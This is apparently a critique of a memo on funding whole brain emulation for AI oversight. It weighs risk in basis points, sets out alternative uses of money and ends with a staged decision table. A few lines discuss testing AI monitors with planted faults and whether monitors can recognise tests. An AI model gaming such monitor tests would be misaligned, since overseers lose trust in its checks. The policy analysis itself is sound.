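The memo's most serious omission is that it never weighs the harm of speeding up AI against the grant's benefit. It estimates that $100 million would speed up AI by 0.8 days, which is tiny, but so is the benefit. Suppose an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by 0.2 basis points, seven times the reduction from the grant's benefit. The grant lowers risk overall only if a year of preparation would lower it by less than about 14 basis points, and people who want a slowdown believe the figure is far higher.

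A grant may do no harm if it funds work that AI developers have little use for. But the benefit is so small that even a slight speedup in AI development could outweigh it. The danger from partial emulations, the subject of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is therefore reason enough not to fund some kinds of research.

The model also ignores benefits to science and medicine. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, emphasises these more than oversight, including studies of how neurological diseases arise and how the brain solves hard computational problems. If a funder would pay half the cost of a project for its scientific value alone, the benefits to oversight need to justify only the other half, and the 0.3 basis points per billion becomes 0.6. Some projects, such as better recordings from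 flies and fish, might be worth their whole cost as ordinary neuroscience.

Emulation research might also help restart AI progress if it stalls. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) argued that if AI has not reached human level by the time computing clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, building larger ones will probably not pay. Developers would then need new ideas, perhaps from the brain, and emulation research would be a good place to look for them. AI's progress since 2024 makes an early stall less likely. Anyone who would welcome a stall as extra time to prepare should also count restarting progress as a harm.

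### The value of finding out early

Early research could be useful even if it saved no time, because it might show that emulation doesn't work. Suppose a $100 billion programme has a 60 percent chance of failing, and a $300 million project on a fly or a fish would have a 50 percent chance of revealing such a failure in advance. If a government were otherwise certain to pay for the whole programme, the smaller project would save $30 billion on average. If there were only a 10 percent chance that a government would go ahead, the project would save $3 billion on average, ten times its cost. At 1 percent, it would break even.

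This is a better argument for a grant now than the one in the memo, but a sensible government would test small animals first anyway and stop if that failed. The early project would therefore save money only if the government was in too much of a hurry to run those tests first. Otherwise it would mostly save time. Under the illustrative moratorium, each month saved raises the chance that emulation arrives in time by about 1.4 percentage points, so a project that saved three months would raise it ten times as much as the memo expects $100 million to.

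Early failure would also help diplomats. Governments negotiating a moratorium have to say how it might end, and emulated overseers are one possible answer. If a fly learned to avoid a smell and every emulation of it lacked that memory, negotiators would know not to rely on that answer.

### Other uses of the money

In the memo's model, the strongest alternative to funding emulation is making a moratorium more likely. In the most favourable case for the $100 million grant, where a moratorium lasts 12 months on average and emulation takes 12 months, the grant lowers the risk by 0.09 basis points. Raising the chance of a moratorium from 10 to 11 percent would lower it by 0.37 basis points, about four times as much. That figure counts only the benefit that comes through emulation, but a moratorium would also give people time for other safety research.

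Nobody knows whether $100 million could raise the chance by a whole percentage point, but a quarter of a point would be enough to match the grant. The money could pay for ways to check how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean's cap would need such checks, and so would any international agreement.

A funder could also try to make a moratorium last longer instead of speeding up research. In the illustration, the programme raises the chance that emulation arrives in time from 19 to 51 percent. Without the programme, the chance would rise by the same amount if the moratorium lasted seven and a half years on average instead of three. Extending it that much might be much harder or much easier than securing a $100 billion budget, depending on why moratoriums collapse. If the most likely cause is cheating, better inspection might improve the chance more than buying microscopes would.

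The money could also go to biological overseers or better AI monitors. Both are useful with or without a moratorium, so their value doesn't have to be multiplied by 10 percent. A fair comparison would give each option the same $100 million and the same tests, such as counting how many planted faults it finds.

### A procedure for deciding

For a grant now, a funder could ask three questions in order:

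1. Would AI developers want the result? If the project is about how the cortex learns, the funder should refuse it or require secrecy from the start.
2. Could the result change a later decision? A test that emulation might fail is worth more than another impressive video.
3. Would the project be worth much of its cost as neuroscience or medicine, even if nobody ever emulated a person?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists projects by price, and the cheapest ones do well on all three. About $100,000 would pay for a list of the most important missing data on each animal, or for standard tests of brain models. About $1 million would fill gaps in the electrical recordings of worms, flies and fish, or label around 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue. With $10 million, a team could attempt a complete worm emulation, or record and scan 5 to 20 individual insects to see how much they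 differ. Attempting to emulate a whole insect brain would cost $100 million or more. Grants at the bottom of this range are available. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* takes applications all year, reviews them every quarter and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline.

The summary also names two questions that researchers must answer before moving on to mammals: how much does a model improve with more or better data, and which structures can it leave out? A funder can use the answers to decide whether to stop. If a fly model's errors shrink steadily as a team adds data from 5, 10 and then 20 flies, the funder can estimate how much data a mouse model would need. If the errors stop shrinking while they are still large, more of the same data won't help, and the funder should pay for a different kind of measurement or stop.

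Later decisions depend on politics and AI as well as biology. The table lists suggested responses to events of each kind. The tests for each animal in the staged budget would still apply.

| What happens | What the funder should do |
|---|---|
| Two well-funded worm projects fail to predict how new worms behave | Stop paying for larger animals |
| An emulated fly or fish learns, and keeps what it learned for as long as the real animal | Raise funding to around $1 billion for the mouse, if rules on secrecy are in place |
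| An AI developer uses a learning rule from the project to improve its models | Freeze all work on learning until independent reviewers have assessed the harm |
| Governments agree on an inspected moratorium that is likely to last at least three years, with powerful AI labour available | Start the full programme and reserve factory capacity |
| A moratorium begins before powerful AI labour exists | Keep to research grants, since emulation is still decades away |
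| AI monitors find planted faults reliably for several years, even when they can't recognise the tests | Stop funding emulation for oversight |
| The moratorium is likely to collapse before the remaining work is done | Cancel the human scan |

A government should repeat the calculation before each payment, counting only the money and time still needed. Suppose the marmoset tests have gone well, the moratorium still holds, and the human scan and its tests would take nine months and $75 billion. The chance of finishing in time is e^(−9/36), or 78 percent. With the memo's 10 percent chance that emulated people are useful, the remaining work is worth about 1 basis point per billion dollars. That is three times the value per dollar of the whole programme when it began under the same moratorium.

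Almost any programme will look better near the end, including one that should never have started, because the earlier costs no longer count. To guard against this, the funder should also revise the 10 percent chance of usefulness. If the emulated monkeys turned out timid or erratic in ways the originals were not, and reviewers cut that chance to 2 percent, the same $75 billion would buy only 0.2 basis points per billion. People whose jobs depend on the scan shouldn't choose that number, and the funder should appoint the reviewers before the first mouse results come in.
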